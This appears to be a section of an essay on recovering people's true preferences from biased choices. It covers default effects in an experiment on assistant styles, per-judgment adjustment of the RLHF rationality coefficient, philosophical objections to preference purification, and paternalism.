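The third assumption is the weak point when signals share a distortion. Suppose both versions of the sign-up page falsely describe style A as "the favorite of successful founders". Suppose also that the 40% of users who always choose A include 25% of all users who would always choose B without this description, and that everyone else ignores it. With an accurate page, 15% would always choose A, 55% would always choose B and 30% would be swayed, so A's true share is between 15% and 45%. If the swayed users divide evenly, it is 30%. The experiment still produces a range of 40% to 70%, and the error can't be detected from its data.

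Goldin and Reck give a similar example, in which people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. If impatience affects their choices whichever payment is the default, varying the default won't reveal it. The solution is to vary both causes. The developer could remove the description from a random half of the pages and calculate separate ranges for the pages with and without it. A third distortion present on all the pages could still bias the result.

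The range of 40% to 70% also leaves out sampling error. With 400 users per page, adding a 95% margin of error at each end widens the range to about 35% to 75%.

### Narrowing the range

A developer can narrow the range by making users less easily swayed. Goldin and Reck use the term *decision quality instrument* for anything that does this without changing what people prefer, such as giving them more time to decide.

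Suppose the developer tests a clearer sign-up page on another random group, and 56% choose A when the page preselects A, while 46% choose A when it preselects B. Then 46% choose A whichever option is preselected, 44% always choose B, and only 10% follow the preselection. This narrows the range for A's true share to between 46% and 56%.

The comparison also shows that 20% of users were swayed by the first page but not by the clearer one. Within this group, those who prefer A make up 6% of all users and those who prefer B make up 14%, so 30% of the group prefers A, compared with 57% of the users who were consistent from the start. Applying the 57% to the whole population would have overestimated A's share. These calculations assume that the clearer page doesn't make anyone more easily swayed.

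### Lowering the assumed rationality of suspect judgments

Analysts can also correct individual judgments. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adjusting β, the rationality coefficient, separately for each judgment. For each comparison, an AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, then estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The method then sets

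β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

Lowering β only for suspect judgments can change which answer the reward model ranks first. Suppose three annotators prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. If the AI judge gives each of the three biased judgments a β of 0.05 and the correct one a β of 0.95, the biased answer has a total weight of 0.15 and the correct answer has 0.95, so the reward model learns to prefer the correct answer.

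Horter and colleagues tested this on a large collection of questions designed to provoke 29 known biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with an answer typical of the bias, and simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased one. They trained a reward model on these simulated preferences and used it to train a small language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. The following table shows the results after training.

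| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training with a fixed β on mostly biased labels almost eliminated correct answers, while the adjusted version did better than the untrained model in every case. The adjustment didn't significantly reduce accuracy on a separate truthfulness test.

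The method works only for biases that the AI judge can recognize. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training on a fixed β. For the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by no more than one point. For some biases, the judge consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts.

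A developer therefore needs a list of biases in advance, and examples in which the right answer is known. That is feasible for errors in probability, but nobody knows how much encouragement Maria should want. An AI judge trained on human ratings may also have learned the annotators' bias toward praise, and would then fail to flag the judgments that praise had distorted. This experiment also used simulated labels, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real annotators.

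### Whether there is a preference to recover

All these corrections seem to assume that people have true preferences underneath their mistakes. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to reconstruct these preferences *preference purification*, and argue that it relies on an implausible picture of the mind. In this picture, a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside each person, and human psychology is a faulty shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants.

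In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug gave it a median value of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But that doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct figure.

Even perfect reasoning may not give a person a stable preference, which is a problem for purification if the correct figure is defined as what the person would choose without errors. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these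 facts may not determine whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by choosing whichever is displayed more prominently, just as Joe does.

Research in psychology supports a related objection. Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than retrieve one they already have. Bernheim finds this view convincing. At any moment, he writes, he may be worried about money, pleased with his work, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling of well-being. He combines these into a single judgment only when he has to answer a question or make a choice, and the weight he gives each may depend on the circumstances.

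Agreement between signals is harder to interpret when people construct their preferences on the spot. If Maria forms a view of answer A while reading it, she may use that view for her choice, her rating and her stated preference. The three signals would agree because they all come from the same judgment, but she might form a different one tomorrow.

Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that even if people ought to have consistent preferences, analysts can err by settling those preferences for them. Someone may waver between a small, tasteful apartment with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. Rationality may require them to settle on one, but it doesn't determine which, and their existing desires may not either. An analyst who picks for them will probably be guided by the analyst's own values. Thoma notes that writers on consumer choice tend to assume that people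 really prefer the healthier food.

### Replies to the objections

Bernheim replies that choices should be overruled only when they rest on a misunderstanding. He distinguishes *direct judgments*, about things people want for their own sake, from *indirect judgments*, about ways of getting them. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box over a red one because she thinks the yellow box contains bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples, which she prefers to pears. Correcting her choice of box respects her taste in fruit without assuming that she has a perfectly rational agent inside her.

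Infante and colleagues also accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, people who choose a more expensive tariff for the same amount of energy are presumably making an error. The two sides therefore agree about mistakes of fact, and the objection is strongest where no fact is in dispute. If Maria chooses style A because she believes its cost estimates are more accurate, a developer can show that she is wrong. If she knows they are less accurate and wants the encouragement anyway, the developer has no misunderstanding to correct.

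The boundary is less clear when people misjudge their own future feelings. Maria might reject style B because she expects criticism to upset her for days, when she would get over it in an hour. Bernheim would count this as an indirect judgment, because the assistant is a means to a state of mind. A critic could object that almost any choice involves such a prediction, so analysts could overrule nearly everything. Bernheim answers that research has found faulty judgment only in limited areas. The developer would need evidence about how people like Maria actually feel after using style B, rather than a general theory that people fear criticism too much.

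Reporting a range addresses much of the remaining problem. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids the precision fallacy because it leaves comparisons open when a person's choices vary without a clear mistake. Infante and colleagues consider the unrefined version of the method rather unhelpful because it so often gives no ranking. The missing rankings are a real drawback, but they may simply reflect how little the person has decided.

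Beck (2023) defends purification itself in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, arguing that it doesn't need an inner rational agent if we understand rationality as a requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than as a process of reasoning inside the person. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't by itself show which of several consistent sets of preferences an analyst should attribute to someone who wavers.

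### Paternalism

A corrected estimate can also be objectionable because of how someone uses it. If Maria asks for encouragement and the developer gives her criticism because a model has calculated that she "really" wants it, the developer has overridden her decision about her own life. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this danger arises when a language model decides what is true despite a person's explicit feedback. They defend their method by arguing that it reinterprets judgments only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

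That defense works best for questions such as which of two events is more probable. It is much weaker for matters of taste, and even a well-established bias doesn't show that a particular annotator was biased. If a developer wants to promote health or candor regardless of what people want, Thoma recommends doing so openly and under democratic control, without describing the result as people's own preferences.

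Sometimes analysts can't avoid deciding for others. Bernheim and Rangel mention young children and people with dementia, whose choices may mostly rest on misunderstandings. They suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making is sound. Maria is not in this position, so uncertainty about her preferences is a reason to ask her rather than decide for her.

### Deciding what to do with an estimate

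The following steps, in this order, apply these arguments to a practical decision:

1. *Correct the estimate* if the signals rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding and an experiment shows how people respond without it. If users choose style A because of the false claim about successful founders, the developer should remove the claim and use the new responses.
2. *Report a range* if several defensible conditions give different results and nobody can show that one of them involves a mistake. The report should state the assumptions and the distortions that the experiment did not vary.
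3. *Gather another signal* if the decision depends on where in the range the truth lies, or if one distortion could be present in every condition. The new signal should be one that the suspected cause can't reach, or should come from people who are harder to sway.
4. *Leave the choice to the person* if the evidence still doesn't settle the decision, or if people seem to have no settled preference.

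A wide range is often enough to make a decision. If the developer will keep offering style A as long as at least a fifth of users prefer it, a range of 40% to 70% settles the question, even after allowing for sampling error. If the developer can maintain only one style and wants to keep the more popular one, the same range is inconclusive because it includes 50%.

The sign-up page influences users even when it leaves the choice to them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the cafeteria example, pointed out that the food has to be in some order, and any order affects what people take. But the developer can reduce the influence by preselecting nothing, showing the two styles in random order with a sample answer from each, and making it easy to switch later. Maria could then use style A for daily encouragement and switch to style B before she signs a lease.
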